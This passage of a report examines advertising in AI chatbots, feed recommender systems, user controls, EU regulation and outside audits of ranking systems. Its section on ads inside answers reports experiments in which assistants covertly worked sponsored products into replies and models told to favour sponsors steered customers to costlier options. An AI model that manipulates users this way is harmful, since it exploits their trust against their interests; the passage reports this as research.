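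The difference seems to come from settings and location. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a separate help page for users, describes these arrangements:

| Setting | What can influence the choice of ad |
|---|---|
| Personalisation off | The current conversation and basic context, such as general location and language |
| Personalisation on | Also ads the user has hidden or clicked |
| Personalisation on, with past chats and memory enabled | Also earlier conversations and what ChatGPT has remembered about the user |

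Personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Pogorelec's article probably describes the European arrangement, because it appeared on 31 August, the day OpenAI announced that businesses across Europe could buy ads directly.

When personalisation is on, the signals can include ChatGPT's own personalised replies. If ChatGPT recommends a camping trip because it remembers that the user likes walking, that recommendation could help trigger an ad for tents. The user might then ask about tents, which would give the ad system another signal for showing tent ads.

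### What separates the ads from the answers

OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. That is separate from promising that data from ads don't train the model that writes the answers, or that ad revenue doesn't affect what OpenAI wants ChatGPT to do. The evidence for these three claims is quite different.

OpenAI makes a reasonable technical case that ads don't enter ChatGPT's answers. It says the ad services, models and code are separate from the system that writes replies, so an ad can fail to load without delaying the answer. It also says ChatGPT has no access to an ad unless the user shares it by choosing "Ask ChatGPT". But NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) objects that users can't check this account without access to the training data and methods. A model that had learned during training to favour certain products could do so without a live connection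 to the ad system.

It is less clear whether OpenAI uses ad data to train the answering model. OpenAI states that viewing, hiding or clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory. Memory consists of facts that ChatGPT keeps about one user, so this statement does not cover training, which changes the model for everyone. The company's help page on training mentions conversations and ratings but not ad clicks, so it neither permits nor rules out training on ad clicks.

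Ads can also affect the training data indirectly. If a user chooses "Ask ChatGPT" and discusses an ad, the advertiser's words become part of the conversation, which OpenAI may train on unless the user has opted out. Someone who sees an ad for a meal kit might also ask about that brand later. Keeping the ad and chat software separate would not prevent this, because the user brings the ad into the conversation.

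The main evidence about product goals is a statement of principle. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and adds that the company puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue. The commitment on time spent is useful and more specific than most feed companies have made, but it doesn't cover how often people return. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that OpenAI does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal memo in October 2025 set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo predates the ads, so advertising isn't the only reason to want people to come back, but ads now make each return worth more.

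Revenue already affects the free product in one openly stated way. Free users can turn ads off, but then they get fewer messages and lose access to tools such as image generation. This seems a fair exchange, since each message costs money to answer.

The pressure is likely to grow. OpenAI's ad revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), its goals were $2.5 billion for 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. Reaching $100 billion would take some combination of more users, more conversations, more ads per conversation and higher prices. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI when the ads began, argued in the New York Times in February 2026 that the first ads would probably follow the company's principles, but the business would create strong incentives to override them later.

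In March, OpenAI reported encouraging early results. Ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, and people rarely dismissed them. But that was less than seven weeks after launch, and Google's research on ads blindness found that reactions to ads can take months to appear. OpenAI also didn't publish the measures, so outsiders can't tell whether those measures would detect a small loss of trust.

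Critics also question how private the ad data are. OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views or clicks. But Rijo (2026) reports in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* that StackAdapt, an advertising company, lets its clients show people who saw their ads in ChatGPT further ads on internet-connected televisions and websites. How StackAdapt matches a view to a person is unexplained. It might do so without identifying anyone to the advertiser, in which case OpenAI's statement would still be true. Even so, an ad someone saw beside a private conversation would influence which ads appear on their television.

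### What happens when ads enter the answer

Several experiments have tested putting ads inside a chatbot's replies, which OpenAI rules out. In *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its replies and tested it on 179 people. Participants had trouble noticing the ads and preferred replies with hidden ads to replies without them. A company that trained its assistant on ratings like these could unintentionally teach it to advertise.

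*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi et al., 2026) measured how commercial persuasion by an assistant affects what people choose. In two experiments, 2,012 participants picked an e-book using either an ordinary search engine or an assistant. A fifth of the books had been randomly designated as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine, which is close to chance, and 61.2% of the time when the assistant tried to persuade them. Most didn't notice the steering. Adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference, which is a problem for regulators who rely on labels.

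Because the sponsored books were chosen at random, the difference can't be due to their quality. But the participants had little at stake, and people may resist more when choosing a mortgage or a doctor. The assistant also had instructions to promote the books, so the experiment measures what an operator could do if it wanted to.

Models mostly seem to follow such instructions. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models by telling them to favour a sponsor whose interests conflicted with the customer's. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored option that cost almost twice as much in 83% of cases. When the customer had already decided what to buy, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 94% of cases. These models are no longer the newest, and neither result shows how ChatGPT behaves with its real instructions. But the results suggest that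 the separation depends more on OpenAI's decisions than on any tendency of the model to refuse.

OpenAI is also testing a format that makes the boundary less obvious. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which let users who click an ad chat with an agent that a business has sponsored. ChatGPT's own answer stays free of advertising, but the user moves from an assistant that is supposed to be neutral to one that represents a seller, within the same app. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that a label alone may not be enough to make people wary.

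### How Meta uses conversations

Meta announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025) that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise ads and other content on services such as Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, a person who chats with Meta AI about hiking then sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. At the time, over a billion people used Meta AI each month.

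Meta says it doesn't use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to choose ads. When it began using other conversations for this purpose, it initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Elsewhere, people can adjust their ad preferences and feed controls, but Meta didn't offer a way to stop their conversations being used for ads. ChatGPT users who turn off personalisation still get ads based on the current conversation, but not on earlier ones.

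More important for the feedback loop, a conversation in ChatGPT helps choose the ad below the reply, whereas one on Meta's services can also change the feed, which already learns from how people respond to what it shows. Suppose someone asks Meta AI one question about hiking on behalf of a friend. The feed shows a few hiking videos, the person watches two of them, and the ranking system records an interest in hiking. That person may later ask the assistant about boots, which would look like confirmation of the interest. Ranking by clicks alone could have produced the same loop, but only after the person came across a hiking video.

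## What a person needs in order to understand and steer the system

Legibility is the degree to which people can understand what a system does with their data, what its objective is and how their actions affect it. The person who asked Meta AI about hiking on a friend's behalf would see the hiking videos, but not the reason for them. To correct the mistake, they would have to know that the conversation had affected the feed, and which setting to change.

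*Human-Data Interaction* (Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues, 2014) proposes a field of study with legibility as one of its three themes. In the paper, legibility means that data and algorithms are transparent and comprehensible to the people they concern. Agency is people's capacity to act within the system, for example by opting out or correcting an inference. Negotiability is support for changing those decisions as circumstances change. In the hiking example, legibility would let the person see that the system had inferred an interest from their question, agency would let them delete that interest, and negotiability would let them restore it next year if they took up hiking themselves.

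Mortier and colleagues treat legibility as a precondition for agency, since people can't deliberately steer a process they don't understand. They describe the process as a feedback loop whose effects people may not be able to see.

### Legibility, transparency, explainability and control

Transparency means releasing information. Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) announced 22 "system cards" that describe how the company ranks content. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, the last step ranks reels higher if the system predicts they "will provide more value for you". Meta has disclosed this step, but readers can't tell from the word "value" how much a minute of viewing counts compared with a share.

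Explainability means giving the reason for one output, as when the invented video site tells a viewer that it recommended a sourdough lesson because they had watched two bread videos. Control means that a person can change the result, perhaps with a "Not interested" button. A site can offer any of these without being legible. For example, it could publish code that few users can read, or provide a working button that nobody can find.

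A practical test of legibility is whether an ordinary user can answer four questions:

1. What has the company recorded about me?
2. What does the system aim to increase?
3. What will my next action change?
4. Who pays for the result?

None of these requires much mathematics. The sourdough viewer needs to know that finishing one lesson may bring more baking videos next week, but doesn't need the formula for predicted viewing time.

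### What an ad notice explains

Many platforms attach a "why am I seeing this ad" notice to each advertisement. If the running-shoe shop from the earlier example advertises in a feed, its notice might read, "This shop wants to reach people aged 25 to 54 in the United States who are interested in running."

| Question | What the notice reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| What has the company recorded about me? | An interest in running, an age range and a country | What the viewer did to seem interested in running |
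| What does the system aim to increase? | Nothing | The shop is paying for purchases, so the platform looks for likely buyers |
| What will my next action change? | Nothing | A click may bring more shoe ads and make this one cheaper to run |
| Who pays for the result? | The shop | The platform earns more if the viewer stays to see more ads |

The most serious omission is how the platform chose this viewer from the millions who may fit the shop's description. A notice that listed only the advertiser's criteria could not have revealed the skewed delivery that Ali and colleagues found. Meta has since shifted more of the audience selection from advertisers to its own models, so such a list is now even less informative.

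Notices can also be wrong about the advertiser's criteria. In *Investigating ad transparency mechanisms in social media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) ran their own Facebook campaigns so they could compare the true criteria with the explanations people received. The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Facebook named at most one of the attributes an advertiser had selected, and it favoured the most common one. If a clinic targeted people interested in both music and a rare disease, the notice would mention music, so an advertiser could hide a sensitive criterion by adding a common one.

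Andreou and colleagues also examined Facebook's Ad Preferences page, which lists attributes the company has inferred about a user, and found that it was often incomplete and vague. Facebook has since revised its notices, so the details are dated. The method is still useful because a user who sees only the notice cannot tell that something is missing.

### When people don't know that a feed is filtered

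Some people may not know that there is a system to understand. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, studied 40 Facebook users and found that 25 did not know that software was selecting the posts in their feed. The researchers built a tool that showed participants their ordinary feed next to everything their friends had posted.

Participants had often assumed that friends whose posts they didn't see had chosen to exclude them. The paper's title quotes someone who had drawn a conclusion about a friendship from what Facebook's ranking left out. Such mistakes could also affect the data, because a person who thinks a friend has lost interest may stop commenting on that friend's posts, and the ranking system would then record less interest between them.

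When Eslami and colleagues contacted participants two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with Facebook as before, but they used it more actively and felt more in control. The sample was small, and many more people have probably heard of feed algorithms since 2015. Still, the follow-up suggests that explaining a ranking doesn't have to drive users away. Surveys about feeling in control are a poor test of legibility, because participants felt more in control even though Facebook's ranking hadn't changed.

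### Whether the "Not interested" button works

In its *Quantitative study*, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's controls on volunteers. They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. The extension randomly assigned each person's button to send YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for a placebo group, nothing. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 people took part, of whom 6,147 rejected at least one video.

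Research assistants then compared rejected videos with later recommendations and judged whether each pair was similar enough to make the recommendation a bad one. The table combines the rates that Tubefilter (2022) reported with the reductions in Mozilla's *Does this button work?*

| What the button sent | Bad recommendations | Reduction compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
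| "Dislike" | 35% | 12% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The 39% is a share of the video pairs Mozilla counted, although Tubefilter describes it as a share of participants. Mozilla drew these pairs from a group that was especially likely to be similar, so the figure doesn't mean that 39% of ordinary recommendations were unwanted. The comparison between buttons is more informative. Even the best button prevented less than half of the bad recommendations.

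A test with simulated users gave a much better result. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had automated accounts watch 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion. Each account then repeatedly tried one way of getting rid of the topic. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing on average 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage. No method significantly reduced the topic among the suggestions beside a playing video.

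The two studies measured different things. The simulated accounts repeatedly rejected videos from the unwanted topic. Mozilla's volunteers pressed the button when they chose, and may have kept watching similar videos. As Liu, Wu and Resnick point out, the volunteers could also use YouTube's own buttons, which makes the groups harder to compare. Mozilla counted suggestions beside videos as well as those on the homepage. The 88% is therefore probably closer to what a persistent user could achieve on the homepage, and the 11% closer to what an ordinary user gets from pressing the button once or twice. A user who presses it once and sees little change may reasonably conclude that it doesn't work.

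A button also can't help people who don't know about it. In a survey of 300 American YouTube users, Liu, Wu and Resnick found that 44% were unaware of "Not interested". Among those who knew of it, 83% had used it against unwanted recommendations, and they rated its effectiveness at 3.4 out of 5. They thought "Don't recommend channel" worked better, which contradicts the simulation but matches Mozilla's experiment.

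### What happens when someone watches again

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran a more controlled test on TikTok. They recorded one account's viewing history and replayed it to TikTok's servers from new accounts. They could then make these accounts behave differently from one another, starting from the same history. In the first test, the original account had shown an interest in cooking, and each copy browsed another 200 videos.

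| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Watch them | 30.5% |
| Skip them | 16% |
| Watch them, then mark them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The last figure wasn't significantly different from the share in a feed that TikTok hadn't personalised. So the button worked, and it worked better than skipping. But to find it, users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video, and neither step is obvious.

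Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts resume watching the rejected topic while others kept rejecting it, in five runs each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In all five cooking runs, four fitness runs and two betting runs, accounts that had skipped the topic and then resumed watching got significantly more of it than those that kept skipping. For accounts that had pressed "Not interested", the same difference appeared in two cooking runs, two fitness runs and one betting run.

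It isn't obvious that TikTok should prevent this, because people change their minds. A cook who rejects recipe videos during a month off may want them back. Someone trying to stop gambling might want their earlier rejection to count for more than a later lapse. A ranking system that uses only viewing data can't distinguish these two people, so a control would have to let them set how long a rejection lasts.

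The simulated accounts had no other interests and never liked, shared or followed anything, so real users' feeds may respond differently. The researchers also note that a statistically significant change can still be smaller than users expect.

### Letting people edit their inferred interests

Since late 2025, Meta has introduced controls that reveal some of what it has inferred about users. On 10 December 2025, Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for Reels, its short videos (*Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm*, 2025). The feature shows users an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence their recommendations and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. Instagram extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Posts can now carry labels such as "From Running", which users can click to change that interest.

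On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. PPC Land's *meta lets threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that each request lasts 72 hours. This limit prevents an old request from shaping a feed for years, but anyone with a lasting preference has to keep repeating it in public. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt for adding and removing interests.

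There is little independent evidence on these newer controls. In an informal trial for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" as an interest. The next time they opened Reels, the first clip had that label but showed freestyle skiing. Instagram rejected "ads" as a topic to see less of, but accepted "sponsored content". One person's trial can't establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts. Researchers could study both using Kaplan and colleagues' method of copying accounts, by editing the interests of one copy and leaving another unchanged.

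On the four questions, "Your Algorithm" improves on a "Not interested" button. It shows users part of what Instagram has inferred about them and gives them a good idea of what at least one action, editing a topic, will do. But users can't tell from a topic such as hiking whether it came from watching videos or from a conversation with Meta AI. The topic list also leaves out what the ranking is designed to increase and who pays for it.

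Topics are also only one part of a ranking. A feed that weights replies heavily can fill with quarrels whatever topics the user chooses, so someone who replaces politics with running may see quarrels about running. Some common requests can't be expressed as topics. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, points out that users can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow. They can switch to a chronological feed of those accounts, an option listed in Meta's *User Control*, but they then lose the ranking altogether.

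### Rights under European law

The European Union gives people some legal rights to this information. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can obtain a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. They can also ask why the organisation uses the data, who receives it, and where it came from if they didn't provide it themselves.

Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, mainly those with legal or similarly significant effects. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach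 her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much a change in her personal data would have changed the result. Suppose an applicant needs 60 points to pass a credit check and has 55 because she has lived at her address for only one year. Telling her that three years would have added 8 points is more useful than giving her the whole formula. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

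This right is strong for a refused borrower but weaker for the sourdough viewer, because a single recommended video is unlikely to count as a decision with significant effects. The viewer has a stronger right to a copy of the data, although a file with thousands of viewing records may be hard to understand.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with feeds more directly. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms. They must identify the most significant criteria, explain why some matter more than others and describe any options for changing the parameters. They don't have to publish the exact weights. Article 26 requires platforms to show on whose behalf an ad is presented, who paid for it and the main parameters used to decide who sees it.

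Article 38 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour. Under that option, a person's history doesn't shape their own page. The feedback loop can still continue, because a feed that shows everyone the most popular videos uses no profiling but makes those videos more popular.

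An option also has to be easy to find. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* advises people who want videos that aren't personalised to use the search feature in the Feeds tab. Someone who opens Facebook without a search in mind may never come across those videos.

### Objections to explaining more

Explanations can help people game a system. If a site reveals that long comments count for a lot, spammers will write long comments. But people also game systems that companies keep secret, for example by posting full stops to push Facebook posts up the feed. The risk depends on what the company discloses. Exact weights and fraud thresholds help spammers, whereas a list of a user's inferred interests mostly helps that user. The user may also behave strategically, but many users already do so based on guesses, and better information would at least make those guesses more accurate.

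Few people read explanations or change settings. In a British survey that Mortier and colleagues cite, 94% of 1,464 people said they should be able to control the information collected about them, but people who want control may not use it. Social Media Today notes that letting people edit their interests could reduce Reels viewing, but expects that most won't do so. If so, a company can offer controls while losing little viewing, and point to them when critics complain.

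Low use is partly due to design, since many YouTube users had never heard of a button that most of those who knew about it had used. Mortier and colleagues don't expect everyone to manage their data constantly. A few attentive users can find an error that affects many others. Still, the objection is a good reason not to rely on explanations to protect people. Companies should change default settings that harm people who never open a menu.

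The hardest objection to answer is that an accurate account of one item can hide the feedback loop. Suppose baking videos fill 10% of a viewer's page, and the viewer is twice as likely to click on a baking video as on any other. Each week the site gives baking the same share of the page that it had of the previous week's clicks. If $b_t$ is baking's share of the page in week $t$, then

$$b_{t+1} = \frac{2b_t}{1+b_t}.$$

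| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baking videos on the page | 10% | 18% | 31% | 47% | 64% | 78% |

In each of these weeks, the site could truthfully label a video "because you watched baking videos". Baking videos have come to fill most of the page, even though the viewer's taste hasn't changed.

To reveal this, the site would have to report exposure over time as well as the reason for each video. Mortier and colleagues mention a periodic "data statement" that tells people who has accessed their data and how they have used it. The video site could add to such a statement that baking videos had grown from 10% to 78% of the page in five weeks, while the viewer's preference for them over other videos had stayed at two to one. A viewer could understand that without knowing anything about the model, and then decide whether to ask for something else.

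Even this statement would cover only one person's page. No viewer could tell from their own data whether the site had almost stopped showing concert recordings to anyone, or whether concert fans were leaving.

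## How outsiders can document and measure the loop

An investigator would need data on many viewers over many months to find out whether concert fans were leaving the invented video site. A description of the site's model would help little, because baking videos grew from 10% to 78% of one viewer's page even though the site's rule for choosing videos did not change.

Many developers publish a model card, a short document that states what a model is for, how they trained it and how well it performs. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) argues that even a series of model cards isn't enough for a system that its developers keep updating. Model cards don't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected of it or what evidence would change their minds.

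### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues propose Reward Reports, documents that designers revise for as long as a system is in use. The name comes from reinforcement learning (RL), but the format suits any model that a company retrains on its own results. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper for policymakers, describes companies' ordinary use of machine learning as "human-driven RL" because engineers can do the learning algorithm's job. Pinterest's engineers fit this description because they chose between models based on how each affected retention.

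The format covers feedback at three levels. On the video site, the page reacts to each viewer's history (control feedback), the model changes every Sunday (behaviour feedback), and creators may film more baking lessons because those get more views (exogenous feedback). Nobody can foresee all of this at launch, so the report has to change along with the system.

A Reward Report has six sections. The right-hand column of the table is an invented illustration for the video site.

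| Section | What it covers | Entry for the video site |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when this objective applies, whom to contact | The recommendation team; in force from 1 March |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the quantities the system optimises, other quantities to watch, known failures | Increase minutes watched. Also watch survey ratings and account closures. Known failure: long videos rank too high |
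| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects, what explanations they get, how they can object | Viewers, creators and advertisers. Creators can ask why a video lost exposure |
| Implementation | How the system measures its reward, which responses from people the designers allow for, how data reach the next model | Retrain every Sunday on four weeks of logs. Assume that tastes stay fixed for a month and that creators don't react. Fill 1% of places at random |
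| Evaluation | Tests before and after launch, and how far to trust them | Test each model on the latest week's log, which can't reveal why people leave |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, what triggers an early revision, a log of changes | Revise every three months, or at once if a topic's average share of the page doubles within a month or concert fans close accounts at twice the usual rate |

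If most pages changed as the baking viewer's did, baking's share would reach 31% in week 3 and trigger a revision, well before it got to 78%. The new entry in the log of changes might read, "Baking has tripled, but surveys show no change in taste. We now fill 5% of places at random." Gilbert and colleagues consider this log the main difference from other kinds of documentation. Outsiders could also test the assumptions, for example by surveying creators to find out whether they really don't react.

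The obvious weakness is that the company writes the report, so it can choose triggers that will never fire. Gilbert and colleagues worked with Meta's designers on a sample report for BlenderBot 3, Meta's 2022 chatbot. The sample report raised useful questions, such as how often Meta would retrain the model and what outputs would make the designers take it offline. But their paper illustrates the format without testing whether it changes what companies do. One trigger the paper suggests would help with the conflict of interest by letting a defined group of affected people demand an audit.

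### What X's published code reveals

Published source code can leave out much of what outsiders need to study a ranking system. Twitter, now X, published much of its ranking code in March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that the release contained code for training the models but not the trained models or the data, which would have exposed users' private behaviour. The weights on likes and replies were also missing from the code, because Twitter changed them often and stored them elsewhere, but it published them separately. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (2023) notes that researchers couldn't rebuild the main ranking model from what was available.

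The code showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warns against reading this as two to four times the audience. If the top post in a feed scores 10, a post whose score is quadrupled from 2 to 8 stays below it, but one raised from 3 to 12 moves into first place. There it will probably attract more replies and so get higher predictions later. The size of the effect depends on this feedback loop, which the code doesn't contain.

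X updated this code in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined its roughly 615,000 lines by tracing each decision in the finished feed back to its source. They found 13 places where code that runs depends on something X didn't publish. For example, all 30 ranking weights had a placeholder value of zero. X's language model, Grok, could label posts as "spam" or "low quality", but the release didn't define either term. Paying subscribers no longer got an explicit boost, but the ranking model still received their subscription status as an input, with unknown effect.

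The audit also shows how easily outsiders could misread published code. X had left in old code that the new system didn't use, including 36 references to settings that no longer existed. Bekavac and Mayer say that if they hadn't checked which parts could run, they would have reported mechanisms that X had already dropped.

In January 2026 X separately published a rewritten system, which this audit didn't cover. The new system uses a Grok-based model to predict each kind of engagement directly from users' histories. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann argues that any bias towards populist content no longer appears in the code, because the model learns it from what gets attention. X's documentation for a May update (X, 2026) includes a small trained model and the formula for combining predictions, but not the formula's weights. According to Antipov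 (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, X added the weights it uses and its filtering code on 13 August.

The missing weights mattered because the formula alone does not determine which post ranks first. In the earlier example of the kitchen photo and the parking dispute, the dispute ranks first if the weight on replies is above about 10.8. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X's published weight on replies was 13.5 in 2023 and 5.0 in August 2026. With the other invented weights unchanged, the dispute would rank first with the 2023 weight and the photo with the 2026 weight.

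Incomplete code can still support useful experiments. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking and ran it on posts from the 2024 election. Replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to unreliable sources, compared with 46% for reliable ones. Changing the weights in their simulation did little to reduce the advantage of unreliable posts, but holding back any post with few predicted replies or quotes did reduce it. This rule treats replies as a sign of thought, but X's former head of product blamed predicted replies for much of the site's ragebait, so a real feed using the rule might show more posts that start arguments.

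Outsiders also can't confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026, Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to open the entire code base after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the code matches the live system (TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026)). This check would help, but X would have to repeat it because the weights and model keep changing.

### Testing a system without its code

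Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which examined source code directly. Most investigators instead study what a platform shows people, using methods suited to different questions.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted accounts | How the feed responds to a chosen behaviour | How real people behave, and whether the feed changes them |
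| Donated data | What real people saw and did, sometimes over years | What they would have done with a different feed |
| Browser-extension experiments | How a changed page affects real people | How creators and retrained models would react if everyone had that page |

Scripted accounts isolate causes well, as in Kaplan and colleagues' test of TikTok's controls. But a script that watches every cooking video to the end is poor evidence of how often a person would.

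Donated data come from people who share their records, perhaps after requesting a copy under the GDPR. Estimates for small groups are imprecise because few of their members donate. If concert fans are 2% of the video site's viewers, 1,000 donors will include about 20 of them. If half of those 20 saw no concert recordings last month, the estimate for all fans would have a margin of error of 22 percentage points. Fans who have already left the site probably won't donate.

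Researchers can use a browser extension to compare or change feeds without the platform's help. Milli and colleagues compared feeds in their audit of Twitter, and an experiment on X moved hostile political posts down people's feeds.

The methods work best together. Earlier audits of X found that its feed favoured right-leaning and hostile posts. Researchers could use the code to help determine whether such a skew comes from the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights or the boost for paying accounts. Bekavac and Mayer add that the source could matter for legal liability, because the law tends to shield platforms from responsibility for users' posts but not for their own design decisions.

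### Measuring a platform's power over behaviour

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a single measure of how much a platform can change what its users do. Let $z(u)$ be what user $u$ does now and $z_f(u)$ what they would do if the platform took action $f$, such as introducing a different ranking. If $U$ is the set of users and $F$ the set of possible actions, performative power is

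$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\mathbb{E}\,[\text{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))].$$

In words, it is the average change in behaviour under whichever action changes behaviour most. Suppose three viewers of the video site watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political videos a week, and would watch 14, 19 and 37 minutes under another ranking. The changes are 4, 1 and 7 minutes, so the average is 4. The second viewer's decrease counts as a change of 1 minute instead of offsetting the others' increases. The site's power is therefore at least 4 minutes, and it could be higher, because an untested ranking might change viewing more.

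An investigator can estimate performative power without knowing the platform's objective or defining its market, which is often difficult in competition cases. Hardt and colleagues also prove that a platform with little performative power gains little by steering people instead of learning from existing data. In their economic model, personalisation increases this power and competition reduces it, sometimes to zero when two firms offer identical services. People may follow a platform's suggestions because those suggestions are good, so high performative power doesn't prove harm.

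*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) applied the measure to web search. The researchers built a Chrome extension called Powermeter, which 85 volunteers used for about four months from September 2023. At each search, the extension randomly left the page unchanged, swapped two of the top three results, or hid advertisements or shopping boxes. It recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google. The researchers discarded each person's first four days of data, in case knowing they were in a study changed how people behaved at first.

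On average, the first result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it moved down one, a loss of 44%. Moving it down two places cost it over half its clicks. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, the researchers estimated these further effects:

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Add the shopping box | 23% |
| Add ads and the box | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
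| Add ads and the box, and move the result down one place | 66% |

The experiment also shows how a ranking can reinforce itself. In every arrangement, whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. A search engine that ranked by those clicks would have kept any of these orders. But Google's usual first result got more clicks at the top than other results did there, so Google's order did partly reflect relevance.

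In a thought experiment for the European Commission's case about Google Shopping, the researchers then assumed that a shopping site gets 80% of its search visits from Google, and 70% of those while it ranks first or second. If the largest loss in the table applies in first place and a somewhat smaller one in second, Google could influence about $0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.66$, or 33%, of the site's search visits.

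Only 3.2% of the recorded clicks came from pages with a shopping box. The researchers recruited the volunteers personally, so other people might respond differently. The experiment measured immediate clicks, so we can't tell from it whether a year of worse results would make people trust Google less or switch to another search engine.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users some rights to explanations and requires very large platforms to provide more information to regulators and researchers. Article 34 makes these platforms assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks from the design of their recommender systems, and Article 35 makes them reduce those risks. A good assessment would resemble a Reward Report in some ways, but here too the company writes about itself. Article 39 requires a public archive of advertisements. Researchers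 can search such an archive for scams, but it does not include losing bids or the click rates the platform predicted.

Researchers can get data in two ways under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 40(12), which has applied since 2023, covers information that is already public on the platform. Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks. The Commission adopted detailed rules for these requests in July 2025, and a portal for them opened that autumn. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that applicants must disclose their funding, any conflicts of interest and their plans for the data, and that national coordinators oversee the process. The paper predicted that the first requests would be slow.

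Access to public data has so far been disappointing. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites evaluations in which platforms delayed or refused requests. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports that some platforms reject projects for not being exclusively about systemic risks in the EU, and that the data researchers receive can differ from what ordinary users see. If the posts missing from that data aren't a random sample, their absence could bias an analysis of the feedback loop. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches concerning its advertising archive, researchers' access to data and the misleading design of its paid checkmark. The decision didn't concern how X ranks posts.

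There is less to report on non-public data. Requests are difficult in practice because researchers have to specify data they have never seen. The new rules require platforms to provide data inventories but, according to *Puppets or partners?*, don't settle which categories of data platforms must make available. Bekavac and Mayer's list of dead ends could help, since each entry identifies a missing item and the question it would answer.

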